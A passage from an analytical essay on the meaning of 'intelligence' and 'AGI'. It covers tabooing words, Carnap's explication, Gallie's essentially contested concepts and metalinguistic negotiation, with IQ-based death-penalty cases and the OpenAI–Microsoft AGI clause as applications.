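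Some of the tasks are described in words that also need to be tabooed. People could argue about "Oscar-caliber" as long as they have about "intelligent", unless they agree on a test, such as having a panel read the screenplay alongside recent nominees without knowing who wrote it. The video game task is more straightforward. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that Astra would do well at it, although commercial games are much larger and messier.

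Huang's old test is also a prediction, and Roytburg quotes the analyst Gil Luria as saying that an AI-built company worth a billion dollars is hypothetical until somebody sees one. The early evidence from smaller businesses isn't encouraging. Huxiu describes a San Francisco shop run entirely by an AI, which fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave requests too readily and lost $62,000 in four months.

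The economist Basil Halperin would look at interest rates. If investors expect AI to make the economy grow much faster, they also expect to be richer later, so they have less reason to save now and borrowers have to offer them more. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about a point to real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. Growth of 10 per cent a year would mean real rates near 10 per cent. Roytburg reports that real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, but they started below zero and are still far below 10 per cent.

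Halperin's test has the great advantage of not depending on anyone's definition of AGI, but it doesn't test whether a system is general. It is good evidence of what investors expect and weaker evidence of what Astra can do. A system that could do any office job would hardly move interest rates if investors thought companies would take decades to adopt it, and heavy government borrowing can raise rates regardless of AI.

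### Forecasts that seem to agree

Tabooing the word can also show that people who seem to agree do not. *It's Soon* (Free Press Journal, October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. In November his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). A reader of both headlines might well conclude that the two founders agreed.

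Legg uses "Minimal AGI" to mean a system that can do the kinds of mental work that people can typically do. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including the rarest. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did a few years later. Most people couldn't derive the theory even with modern textbooks. A system that meets Legg's definition could therefore easily arrive in 2027 and fail Hassabis's test without either man's forecast being wrong.

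The two forecasts are compatible but lend each other little support. This is the false consensus that Yudkowsky imagined among his futurists in 2008, except that Legg and Hassabis have both said what they mean. Someone who quoted their dates without their descriptions would create the confusion.

### A new name

In February 2026, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, proposed replacing the term AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI) in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They define SAI as intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and can also fill in the gaps where humans are incapable.

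Goldfeder and colleagues object to "AGI" mainly because people use human beings as the model of generality, and human beings aren't general. Evolution made people good at what they needed for survival and left them bad at most other things. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history. He is poor at chess by the standard of a modern computer, and people call him good because they compare him with other people.

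Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of these resources and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. If both sides stop using the word "general", little of this dispute remains, because one side is describing what a brain could do with unlimited resources and the other is describing what it can do in a lifetime. Goldfeder and colleagues do doubt that a brain with unlimited resources could learn anything computable, but they say their argument would hold even if it could.

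They also require a definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they reject seven existing definitions. They reject OpenAI's because nobody could test a system on every kind of valuable work, especially as new kinds keep appearing. Their own definition seems open to the same complaint, because the number of "important" tasks also keeps growing and people disagree about which tasks are important. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that a definition based on learning at least provides a measure, the speed at which a system adapts to a new task. But someone still has to choose the tasks, as Chollet found, and decide whether earlier training counts.

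By Yudkowsky's rules, SAI is another short label for people to argue over. It may still be worth having, because it moves attention from what a system can already do to what it can learn, and because a research field may need a name for its goal. But it wouldn't have prevented the September dispute. Brockman could have welcomed reporters to the SAI era and pointed to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, and his critics could have replied that abstract games aren't important.

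The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has a more forgiving explanation for the muddle. He says that a target becomes vaguer as people get closer to it. A driver two hundred miles from London can follow the signs to the city, but at its edge has to know which part to go to. Two passengers who had agreed on London may then find that they want to go to different places. Similarly, the language models of 2019 fell so far short of most definitions of AGI that people had little reason to compare the definitions. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that it hadn't turned out that way.

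Huxiu draws the opposite conclusion from the same confusion, arguing that AGI can't have arrived because the dispute would have ended if it had. The dispute is good evidence that Astra falls short of somebody's definition, but Astra may still meet other people's. Agüera y Arcas, for example, thinks language models met his years ago.

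## What is lost when a word is banned

The people who argued about AGI in September 2026 would have lost little by giving up the label, because it was less than thirty years old and had never had a settled meaning. Older words such as "intelligence" may be harder to give up. People have found them useful for centuries, and someone who uses such a word may say something true with it even if they can't put it in other words when asked.

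### Words people can't define

Few people can say what red looks like without naming a colour, but that doesn't mean nothing looks red. Taboo makes this kind of mistake tempting, because someone who asks for a restatement and doesn't get one seems to have won the argument. Yudkowsky comes close to making it in his harsh prediction about religious people who have to do without "God" and "faith".

A member of LessWrong illustrated the mistake with a conversation about the word "surprise". Alice asks Bob and Carol what it means, and both say it means observing an improbable event. Alice replies that she saw a car that morning with the number 8713 on its plate and wasn't surprised, even though any particular four-digit number has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning up. She concludes that their definition must be wrong. Bob decides that his concept was misguided and stops using the word. Carol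 suspects that the word stands for something she hasn't yet managed to describe, and wonders whether it has to do with the length of a description.

Carol's idea is promising. The numbers 7777 and 8713 are equally improbable, but many people would notice 7777. It also has a short description, "four sevens", while the easiest way to describe 8713 is probably to read it out. Perhaps an event is surprising when it is much easier to describe than most events that are just as improbable. Bob had no reason to look for this explanation because he had already discarded the word.

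Another member replied that Bob had misunderstood the technique. A speaker in an argument only has to convey what the word meant in one particular sentence, not describe it well enough for someone to guess it, as in the party game. Alice could say that she glanced at the number plate and thought no more about it, which restates her remark without defining surprise. If Bob's restatement meant something different from the original, he should have tried another.

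This reply seems right, but it limits what the technique can show. If a speaker can't restate a sentence without the banned word, that is weak evidence against the sentence and hardly any evidence against the word. A better test of whether a word means anything is whether people apply it consistently. Two people who can't define "red" will still sort a box of tomatoes in much the same way. "Intelligence" probably passes this test in most everyday cases, if Thorndike was right about how often people agree on what counts as intellect.

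### Names for things nobody understands yet

In 1750 people could ask for water and get it, though nobody knew what it was made of. Someone forbidden to use the word might have asked for the clear liquid that falls as rain and quenches thirst. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that a description like this doesn't capture what "water" means. He imagined a distant planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, which he abbreviated to XYZ. Putnam held that XYZ isn't water, and that it wouldn't have been water in 1750 either, when no chemist could have told the two apart. On his view, people use "water" for whatever has the same nature as the liquid around them, and they can do this before anyone discovers what that nature is.

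If "intelligence" works the same way, defining it early could hinder the science. Defining it as skill with words would have let Cronbach and Meehl's imaginary psychologist dismiss the block-pattern result as a finding about something else.

But a person can taboo a word without defining it. In *Taboo Your Words*, Yudkowsky asks for a description of mechanisms as well as observations, and a speaker who doesn't know the mechanism can admit it. The sailor could talk about whatever the liquid in the barrel is made of. A psychologist could replace "intelligence" with "whatever makes people who do well on one mental test do well on others." This wording leaves the cause for research to identify, and it also reveals the assumption that there is a single cause.

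"Intelligence" may not refer to a hidden nature the way "water" does. If *g* is a common cause, the word could well work like "water". If *g* is only an index, as *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* suggests, there is no hidden nature for the word to refer to. "Intelligence" could also be like "jade", another of Putnam's examples. Jade turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and people kept using the word for both.

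Putnam's argument implies that a program could prove any number of theorems and still not be intelligent. Suppose scientists discover a single mechanism behind human intelligence, and the program that Ines and Tom argue about proves its theorems in a completely different way. The program would then be like XYZ. Ines could answer that "intelligent" is less like "water" than like "fuel", which covers wood, petrol and anything else that people burn for energy. Legg and Hutter's definition treats intelligence this way, since it counts only what an agent achieves. Some people who deny that a machine could be intelligent may be using the word as Putnam thought people use "water". Tabooing the word would help here, because one side would say that the program works differently from a brain and the other that it gets the same results, and both could be right.

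### Groupings that help people predict

Words also let people say a lot quickly. Yudkowsky knew this, and six days after *Taboo Your Words* he published "Where to Draw the Boundary?", an essay on choosing good definitions. He thought the real task was to work out which things are similar, and told readers to admit that dolphins don't belong on a list of fish.

Zack Davis, another LessWrong writer, defended this view in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?*, a follow-up published eleven years later. Davis grants that ancient sailors had good reason to use one word for salmon, sharks and dolphins, since a sailor who heard it could correctly predict that the animal had fins and a streamlined shape. But about 97 per cent of known fish species lay eggs, and a sailor who expected dolphins to do the same would be wrong. Grouping dolphins with monkeys and horses works better for that prediction. Davis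 concludes that people's interests determine what they want to predict, but not which grouping predicts it best.

The program is rather like the dolphin in that the best way to classify it depends on the question. It belongs with mathematicians if someone wants to know whether it can prove a theorem, but with pocket calculators if they want to know whether it will remember Monday's card game.

Davis uses an example about job titles to show how a word can become less informative. Suppose that two-thirds of jobs have low pay and a modest title, and one-third have high pay and a grand title. Applicants can then infer the pay from the title with certainty. To please their staff, companies give grand titles to half of the badly paid employees without raising their pay. Before the change, a title carried 0.918 bits of information about pay, where one bit is the information in the toss of a fair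 coin. Afterwards it carries only 0.252 bits, and a job with a grand title is as likely to have low pay as high pay. Banning titles would remove the remaining information, unless advertisements described the pay instead.

The blogger Scott Alexander has defended the word "intelligence" by comparing it with "strength". Someone who can lift a heavy barbell may still lose at arm-wrestling, and there is no single substance called strength. But different measures of strength correlate, so it is useful to know that one person is stronger than another.

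It is possible to estimate how much a word like this tells a listener. Suppose "intelligent" means above average on the general factor, and each test has a loading of 0.71, as in the example with four tests. If scores follow the bell curve, an intelligent person's chance of being above average on any one test is

½ + arcsin(0.71) / π

which is about 75 per cent. A listener who knew nothing about Anna would have said 50 per cent. The word therefore provides only about 0.19 bits of information about her vocabulary score, but it provides as much about arithmetic, block patterns and every other test with the same loading. Without it, a speaker would have to list the tests or say that Anna does better than most people at a wide range of mental tasks. That is no trouble once, but it would be tiresome in a book about intelligence.

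People needn't lose this much when they taboo a word, because they can start using it again once they have sorted out what they meant. They also lose less when the word no longer helps them make good predictions. A person who can prove difficult theorems can nearly always remember a simple card game overnight, so "intelligent" is a fair guide to both abilities in people. The program can prove the theorems but can't remember the game, so anyone who infers from its proofs that it has a good memory will be wrong. This is a good reason to avoid the word when talking about machines, even for people who use it about one another.

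### Demands that never end

Yudkowsky's last rule was to taboo any word in the description that causes trouble, but an opponent can claim to have trouble with any word. If a speaker replaces one word with ten, then each of those with ten more, and does this once again, the description will be a thousand words long, and few listeners could follow it. Sometimes there may be no simpler words to use, as Nadia's advisers found with "ought".

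Davis describes someone who arrives half an hour after the scheduled start and says that whether he was "late" depends on where one draws the boundaries of lateness. This is an "isolated demand for rigor", a strict standard that people apply only to claims they dislike. It works against almost any claim, because hardly anyone can give exact boundaries for an ordinary word. Someone who knows some philosophy can use it to win an argument against someone who doesn't, even when the other person is right.

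A sincere demand to avoid a word can also do harm. Suppose a nurse tells a doctor that a patient has an infection, and a student asks the nurse to explain without using the word "infection". The student may be asking sincerely, and the question would be a good one in a seminar. But the nurse and the doctor already understand each other, and answering would delay the treatment.

A speaker can reasonably ask what problem a word is causing before agreeing to give it up. If the other person suspects that the two of them mean different things by it, or that it carries an unstated assumption, restating the point without the word will probably save time. If the other person can't identify a problem, the speaker can decline. In a long discussion, they can also agree on an abbreviation with a stated meaning, as in Chalmers's subscript gambit.

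It helps if both sides have to give up the word. Without "late" or "not late", the latecomer would have to say that he came at half past nine to a meeting that started at nine, which is what his colleagues were complaining about.

### Improving the concept instead

Explication is an alternative for people who want to keep a word but make it more exact. Carnap set out the method in a 1950 book on probability, a word that scholars then defined in many conflicting ways. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies it to intelligence. Carnap had four criteria for a good replacement concept:

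1. Similarity: people can use it in most cases where they used the old concept, though "considerable differences are permitted".
2. Exactness: the rules for using it are precise enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
3. Fruitfulness: scientists can use it to state many general laws.
4. Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

Carnap also used fish as an example. The everyday concept once covered more or less anything that lived in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap called Piscis, that departed from everyday usage but was more fruitful. He thought one could ask whether such a replacement was satisfactory, or more satisfactory than another, but that strictly speaking it made no sense to ask whether it was right or wrong. Ines and Tom could therefore stop arguing about whose concept of intelligence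 is correct and compare what each is good for. They might even keep both, as Carnap did when he distinguished two concepts of probability, the degree to which evidence confirms a claim and the long-run frequency of an event.

Chen uses the criteria to compare six definitions of intelligence, looking for one that works for both people and machines. The time someone takes to run 100 metres would be an exact and simple definition, but it fails the similarity criterion. Boring's definition has been fruitful in research on people. Chen doubts that it would be as fruitful for AI, partly because a system may have been trained on similar questions and do well on the test without doing well at anything else. The definition also can't be applied to infants, cats or anyone else who can't take the test.

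Chen ends up defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and the ability to benefit from those predictions. A program that forecasts rain perfectly but never acts on the forecast would have only the first. Chen believes that the long debate about how intelligent AI is "can finally come to an end", which seems optimistic. Tom would ask whether a program that forgets its lessons every night really benefits from its predictions. The ranking also depends on how one weighs the four criteria. Chen rejects any definition with a serious weakness in one of them, whereas Carnap treated simplicity as secondary and used it mainly to choose between equally fruitful concepts. And as Chen acknowledges, nobody can be sure that a concept is fruitful until scientists have tried to build theories with it.

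P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication changes the subject. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, handy for a hundred jobs, but that some jobs need a special tool.

Who is right depends on why someone is asking. A laboratory that wants to compare this year's AI systems with last year's needs an exact concept, even if it differs from the everyday one. But suppose a woman asks whether a robot is intelligent enough to look after her elderly father. She may want to know whether it would notice that he was confused, or call for help if he fell, and a score for prediction might not tell her. Tabooing "intelligent" would work better here, because she would have to say what she was worried about, and someone could then test the robot for it.

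### Dropping the word or the tests

Some people would rather give up the word for good. Gatley (2025), in *Education without intelligence*, argues that teachers should avoid "intelligent" just as they already avoid "stupid". She used to teach at schools in England that tested new pupils' general ability and used the results to set their targets. Older pupils took another test, and the schools sent the resulting targets to universities as predicted grades. One test provider claims that 1,200 British schools use its data.

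Gatley thinks schools use the concept of intelligence to decide who needs extra help and who should get a place on a competitive course. Both are worth doing, but she thinks schools could instead look at competence, meaning how good a pupil is at a particular thing at a particular time. A teacher may tell a girl who wants to study medicine that she is the wrong sort of candidate because she has a low score for general ability. If she has instead done badly in a science test, they can discuss what went wrong and what help she needs.

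The philosopher Gilbert Ryle treated intelligence as something like competence, so that a boxer is intelligent at boxing if he boxes well. Michael Hand, a philosopher of education, objected that when he calls his daughter intelligent, he usually has no particular activity in mind. His objection resembles Strawson's complaint that explication changes the subject. Gatley avoids the problem by leaving the meaning of "intelligence" alone and openly proposing that schools talk about something else.

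Gatley also considers three ways to repair the concept. Hand would use "intelligence" to mean an aptitude for activities that involve a lot of theory, which teachers can judge by watching how pupils learn. She replies that teachers' prejudices would affect their judgement. Gardner's multiple intelligences mostly correlate with general intelligence, so many of the same children would get low marks for several of them. The philosopher Catherine Malabou treats intelligence as something that belongs to a community. That spares individual children a low mark, but it doesn't help a teacher decide which of them needs support.

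Gatley's claim that the tests are unfair can be challenged. She cites a report from North Carolina in which Black students' predicted scores on the SAT, a college admissions test, were 104 points below white students' after allowing for other factors. But a gap in average scores doesn't show that a test predicts less accurately for one group than for another. Lubinski (2025) describes valid indicators of future learning and work performance as "predictively unbiased", even though they reveal differences between demographic groups. If that is right, a low score is no more misleading for one group than for another. Selecting by score could still make society more unequal, which Gatley also objects to.

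Her argument about the harm to children is more persuasive, but avoiding the word might not prevent that harm. She says teachers have already stopped calling pupils stupid, yet schools still sort them into sets by ability, and she thinks being in a low set is likely to hold them back. A child in the bottom set for every subject can guess what her teachers think of her ability. Teachers could also replace "intelligent" with "bright" or "able", synonyms that Yudkowsky would ban too.

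Gatley's proposal covers only education. This restriction is sensible, because a psychologist could need the word even if schools are better off without it. Vergauwe and Cowan (2014), in *Assessing and Revising the Plan for Intelligence Testing*, suggest that the concept's usefulness may depend on how one defines it and whether one's purpose is scientific or practical.

Dropping the word also wouldn't require schools to drop the tests. Hand points out that intelligence tests examine what people can already do, so a school could go on testing vocabulary and mathematics and report the results under those names. In 2024 Van Hoogdalem and Bosman proposed that psychologists stop using intelligence tests to assess individuals, which wouldn't require dropping the word. Hemker, Timmerman and colleagues (2025), in *On the usefulness of testing intelligence*, accept some of their concerns about measurement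 error and the influence of a person's circumstances, but call their conclusion too absolute. Clinicians and schools would still have to make decisions, which Hemker and his colleagues argue would be more subjective and error-prone without standardised tests. They recommend combining test scores with other valid information, according to rules set in advance.

Measurement error matters most near a cut-off. The margin of 5 points either way in Pearson's sample report implies a typical error of about 2.6 points. If a selective school's test were equally precise, a child who scored 2 points above the pass mark would have roughly a 78 per cent chance of really belonging above it. For a child who scored 10 points above, it would be almost certain. The school should therefore look for other evidence about the first child, but has little reason to distrust the second child's result on this ground.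 (The margin covers only chance variation on one test, and some people do well on one IQ test and badly on another.)

Hemker and colleagues' point about subjectivity also applies to Gatley. She would prefer people who know the child to decide who needs extra help, using a "more holistic judgement". Yet she rejects Hand's version of intelligence because it relies on teachers' judgement, which may be at least as biased as the tests. Teachers who judged competence informally could be biased in the same way, so a school that followed her advice would still need some standard tests, whatever it called them.

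## When the word itself is what people are fighting over

Suppose a school gives a prize each year to its most intelligent pupil. Ruth, who teaches mathematics, wants to give it to Ella, who solves problems that defeat the rest of the class. Samir, who teaches music, wants to give it to Leo, who can play a piece on the violin after hearing it once. They taboo the word "intelligent" and find that they agree about what each child can do. But there is only one prize, and they still want to give it to different children.

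Ruth and Samir now know that they don't disagree about the children's abilities. That can't end their argument, though, because a description of Leo's playing can't take the place of a prize. People use "intelligent" to praise and confer status, and lawmakers and companies sometimes attach rights, money or punishments to a word. Chalmers acknowledged such cases when he allowed that a law or contract can make the meaning of a phrase matter.

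### Essentially contested concepts

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, tried to explain why some arguments over words never end. Two people who disagree about whether an artist used oils or tempera presumably agree about what oils are, but two people who disagree about whether a picture is a work of art may disagree about how to use the phrase "work of art". Even after they notice this, they usually carry on, each insisting that their own use is the proper one. Gallie thought such disputes could be genuine, with respectable arguments and evidence on each side, even though no argument will settle them.

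He illustrated this with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. One team specialises in bowling fast, another in bowling straight, and another in spin. There are no points or judges, and the champions are whoever plays the game best. Supporters of every team call their own side "the champions", or at least "the true champions", and try to win over everyone else, so they are also arguing about what good bowling is.

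Gallie set seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

1. People use it to credit someone or something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole.
3. People can reasonably rank the parts in different orders of importance.
4. What counts as the achievement may change with circumstances, in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and has some appreciation of their criteria.
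6. All sides derive their use from an original exemplar whose authority they accept.
7. Competition between the sides plausibly helps to sustain or develop the exemplar's achievement.

Gallie added the last two conditions to rule out cases where people merely use one word for two unrelated things. In the championship, the exemplar might be an earlier team that everyone admired, some for its speed and others for its aim. Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, describes the exemplar as a common ancestor that each side claims to represent truly. For democracy, Gallie's exemplar was a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. People who admire that tradition can still disagree about whether democracy mainly means voting governments out, giving everyone an equal chance of office, or taking part in politics all the time.

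"Intelligence" meets the first four conditions fairly easily. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call it a "thick" concept because it both describes and evaluates. A psychologist who reports that a child has an IQ of 85 may intend no judgement, but the parents will probably hear one. Most definitions include several abilities, and people rank them differently. Ines puts solving problems above learning, while Tom does the opposite. The concept can also change unpredictably as new cases appear. The psychologists of 1921 never had to decide whether something that proves theorems but forgets a card game overnight is intelligent.

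Some people, like Ruth and Samir, know that others dispute their use of the word. Many don't, and tabooing the word helps them most, because it shows them that they mean different things by it. If they are then happy to use two words, they had only misunderstood each other, but if each insists on keeping "intelligence" for their own meaning, they have the kind of dispute Gallie described.

Aguilera Briones finds that "intelligence" has several of the features Gallie listed but leaves open whether the rival parties accept a common exemplar. That condition is the doubtful one. The obvious candidate is the human mind. Chollet would probably accept it, but Legg and Hutter and the researchers who proposed "superhuman adaptable intelligence" probably wouldn't, because they don't treat the human mind as the model of intelligence. Gallie was lenient about exemplars and counted art as essentially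 contested even though he admitted that it has several independent traditions. By that standard, a loose collection of admired thinkers might be enough for arguments about people, but it is hardly enough for arguments about machines, where one of the questions is whether the human example should count at all.

Without a shared exemplar, people have little reason to keep fighting over a single word. The fast bowlers and the straight bowlers might be playing two different games, each with its own champions. Similarly, AI researchers could use Chalmers's subscripts to give solving problems and learning separate names.

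It is also uncertain whether the competition does any good. Chollet designed his puzzles because he thought other researchers were measuring the wrong thing, and AI companies then built systems that could solve them, so rival definitions have probably led to better machines. But Gallie warned that such a contest can do more harm than good, and he wondered whether the quarrel over "democracy" merely worsened conflicts that had other causes.

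"Intelligence" may therefore be essentially contested in some arguments about people and merely ambiguous in many arguments about machines. Aguilera Briones needs only the weaker conclusion that better evidence about what AI systems can do won't by itself end the dispute over AGI, because the rival definitions rest on different values. That conclusion seems right whether or not there is an exemplar.

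### Is a racehorse an athlete?

The philosopher Peter Ludlow once heard people on a sports radio programme argue about whether Secretariat, a racehorse, should be on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) use this dispute in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* to explain how people can mean different things by a word and still disagree.

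In a simplified version of the argument, two speakers both know how fast and strong Secretariat was and which races he won. One regularly applies the word "athlete" to animals and the other never does, which is good evidence that they have different concepts. If so, "Secretariat is an athlete" is true as the first speaker uses the word, and "Secretariat is not an athlete" is true as the second uses it. But each speaker is also recommending a way of using the word, and the two recommendations conflict. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which people argue over how to use a word by using it differently.

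Some disagreements about usage are factual disputes rather than negotiations. Suppose a visitor at a party asks what counts as tall in this country, and the host points to a guest whose height everyone can see and says, "Feynman is tall." The visitor learns how the word is used here, not how tall Feynman is. If another guest objects, that guest and the host disagree about how local people use the word, and a survey could settle it.

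Plunkett and Sundell contrast this with two cooks, Oscar and Callie, who have tasted the same chili. Oscar says it is spicy, and Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, and there is no established standard of spiciness for either of them to report. But if everyone in the kitchen calls the chili spicy, Callie will find it hard to justify adding more spice, so she has a practical reason to resist the word.

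Plunkett and Sundell distinguish the immediate topic of a dispute from people's reasons for having it. Having to buy a car together may lead a couple to argue about whether Subarus are good cars, but the argument is still about Subarus. Similarly, the people on the radio were arguing about how to use "athlete", perhaps because they disagreed about whether horses deserve a certain kind of praise.

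Tabooing "athlete" lets them discuss that reason directly. They can agree that Secretariat was a horse and ran extraordinarily fast, and then ask whether a list that honours sporting achievement should include an animal. One might say that a horse doesn't choose to train or compete. The other might reply that the list should honour performances, whoever or whatever produced them. They may never agree, but their arguments are about whom to honour and don't depend on how a dictionary defines "athlete".

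### Intelligences or talents

In *Multiple Intelligences*, the psychologist Howard Gardner (2011) recalls that he was a serious pianist when young and was struck, as a student in the 1960s, by how rarely psychology textbooks mentioned the arts. In *Frames of Mind* (1983), he described seven human faculties, including musical and bodily ones. He no longer remembers when he decided to call them "multiple intelligences" rather than "assorted abilities" or "sundry gifts", but he is "quite confident" that a book called "Seven Talents" would have attracted less attention.

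His colleague David Feldman thought that Gardner chose the word because he wanted to "slay IQ". Gardner denies this and says that neither the documents nor his memory suggests he had much interest in such a fight. He agrees, though, that the word brought him into direct conflict with psychologists who valued IQ tests.

Few psychologists would have disputed that people differ in musical talent. But by calling that talent an intelligence, Gardner implied that it deserved the same respect as skill with words and numbers. Keith Stanovich objected to this and defended the narrower use of the word. Their dispute resembles the one about Secretariat in this respect.

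But Gardner also made a factual claim. He held that the faculties are "relatively autonomous", so that a mind is more like several separate computers than one general-purpose one. He could have said this without the word "intelligence". Researchers can test the claim by measuring how closely the abilities correlate, and so far the correlations count against it.

The question of what schools should teach would also remain. Gardner says that educational goals have to come from people's values, not directly from a scientific theory. Samir could therefore argue for more music lessons without first proving that Leo is intelligent. He might be more persuasive if he used the word, though. Teachers took up Gardner's theory more eagerly than psychologists did, and within about a year of its publication Gardner had met eight Indianapolis teachers who would soon open a school based on it. If people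 listen to an argument because it contains the word "intelligence", that is a good reason to see whether the argument works without the word, but it also gives Samir a reason to refuse to give the word up.

### What speakers think they are doing

An obvious objection is that people on sports programmes think they are talking about a horse, and would probably be annoyed to be told they were negotiating over a word. Plunkett and Sundell accept in *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Speaker Error* (2021) that many speakers "might quite strongly resist" their account.

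Plunkett and Sundell had already replied in 2013 that ordinary speakers have many mistaken intuitions about language. People can speak grammatically for a lifetime without being able to state the rules, so they could well misdescribe their own arguments. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because Plunkett and Sundell can use it to discount almost any protest from the people they describe.

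*Metalinguistic Negotiation and Matters of Language*, a response to the philosopher Herman Cappelen, gives a better reply. People in a metalinguistic negotiation can also disagree about other things, and they often care more about those things than about the word. So a man who says he doesn't care about the word "athlete" may be right, even if he is arguing about the word.

We could find out which he cares about by asking whether he would still object if the radio station renamed its list "the greatest sporting performances" and kept Secretariat on it. He would not if he only wanted people to use "athlete" correctly, but he would if he thought it absurd to honour a horse alongside human beings.

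The theory has limits even if speakers can be wrong about what they are doing. In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, Marques argues that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Two geographers could argue about whether Missouri is in the Midwest without disagreeing about values. And two people who mean exactly the same thing by "cruel" could disagree about whether cruelty is ever justified.

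Tabooing the word can help people make progress in an argument whether or not Plunkett and Sundell have described it correctly, because it brings the practical question into the open. Ruth and Samir would have to stop asking which child is really intelligent and decide what the prize is for, which the technique can't do for them. If the school wants to encourage future scientists, Ella should probably win. If it wants to reward exceptional ability of any kind, it could give two prizes.

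People can sometimes end a dispute over a word by dropping it, as when a school renames a prize. *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett, 2020) lists four things people can do about a defective concept: live with it, abandon it, improve it, or replace it for some purposes. Judges and officials have fewer choices, because they may have to apply a law that already contains the word. For example, two people can agree on what happens when an interrogator waterboards a prisoner and still disagree about whether it is torture. One may use the United Nations definition, which covers severe physical or mental suffering inflicted to get information or to punish, while the other uses the US Justice Department's former standard, which required pain on the level of death, organ failure or lasting damage to an important bodily function. If the law forbids torture,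 whoever defines the word decides what interrogators may legally do.

### IQ and the death penalty

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids the execution of people with intellectual disabilities, but it left the states to determine who they were. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026), the Court referred to medical definitions with three criteria. The person must have significantly below-average general intellectual functioning and significant difficulty with everyday skills such as communication, self-care or work, and both must have begun before the age of 18. An IQ score is evidence about only the first of these criteria.

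Florida nevertheless decided the matter by score alone. Under its law, anyone with an IQ above 70 was not intellectually disabled, whatever the evidence about their everyday skills. A prisoner's life could therefore depend on whether the examiner had used an old or a new edition of the test. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in *Hall v. Florida* (2014), and the majority wrote that intellectual disability "is a condition, not a number". It said that courts must read a score as a range and let a person who scores 75 or below present evidence about everyday functioning.

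The Court later rejected the standards that Texas had applied to a prisoner whose six IQ scores averaged 70.66. The Texas judges had narrowed the margin of error and emphasized the man's abilities over his deficits. In 2019 the justices themselves concluded that he was intellectually disabled.

None of these rulings explained how to treat several scores that are all slightly above 70. Joseph Clifton Smith, whom Alabama had sentenced to death for murder, had scores of 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. A federal district court noted that the lowest could mean a true score of 69, and found him intellectually disabled. The appeals court upheld the decision and later explained that it had considered all the evidence together, not just the lowest score. In 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to decide, in *Hamm v. Smith*, whether and how courts may consider the combined effect of several scores.

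Statistics alone won't provide the answer. If each score has a typical error of 2.6 points, as in Pearson's sample report, and the errors are independent, averaging five scores reduces the typical error to 2.6/√5, or about 1.2 points. Smith's average is 74.6, so the 95 per cent range would be about 72.3 to 76.9, entirely above 70.

But an IQ score is a rank, and a person who averages 74.6 on five tests is rarer than a person who scores 74.6 on one. Few people do equally badly on every test, so averages are less spread out than single scores. If the tests correlate at 0.8, the standard deviation of a five-test average is

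15 × √((1 + 4 × 0.8) / 5) = 13.7

instead of 15. Smith's average is 25.4 points below 100, which is 1.85 of these smaller standard deviations. On the usual scale that is an IQ of 72.3, with a range of 69.8 to 74.8, so 70 is now just inside it. Both calculations are reasonable, and both ignore complications such as practice from taking one test after another.

On 21 May 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without answering the question, which left the ruling in Smith's favour in place. The three liberal justices joined Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett in the majority, according to PBS's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that none of the parties had offered a single scientific method for evaluating multiple scores. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito complained that the Court had failed to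 give lower courts "workable rules".

If the lawyers tabooed "intellectually disabled", they could still agree on Smith's five scores, but they would then have to face the reasoning behind the ban. In *Atkins*, the Court said that people with intellectual disabilities are less to blame for what they do and less able to control themselves, so neither retribution nor deterrence fully justifies executing them. The practical question is whether Smith's impairments reduce his blame enough to rule out the death penalty, which is a much better question than whether his true IQ is 69 or 71.

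It is also a moral question, and judges would answer it differently. If each court decided it afresh, a state might execute one man and spare another with the same scores and history. A rule with fixed criteria is cruder but makes this less likely, which is the strongest part of Alito's complaint. Courts still need such criteria, but they can use tabooing to check that the criteria serve the purpose of the ban.

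### The AGI clause

For OpenAI and Microsoft, a great deal of money once depended on the meaning of "AGI". Huxiu reports that Microsoft first invested $1 billion in 2019 and eventually committed $13 billion. OpenAI insisted on a clause that would end Microsoft's rights to any later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. OpenAI's stated mission was to make sure that AGI benefited all of humanity, and the clause was supposed to stop one company from owning it. But according to Huxiu, the contract didn't define AGI.

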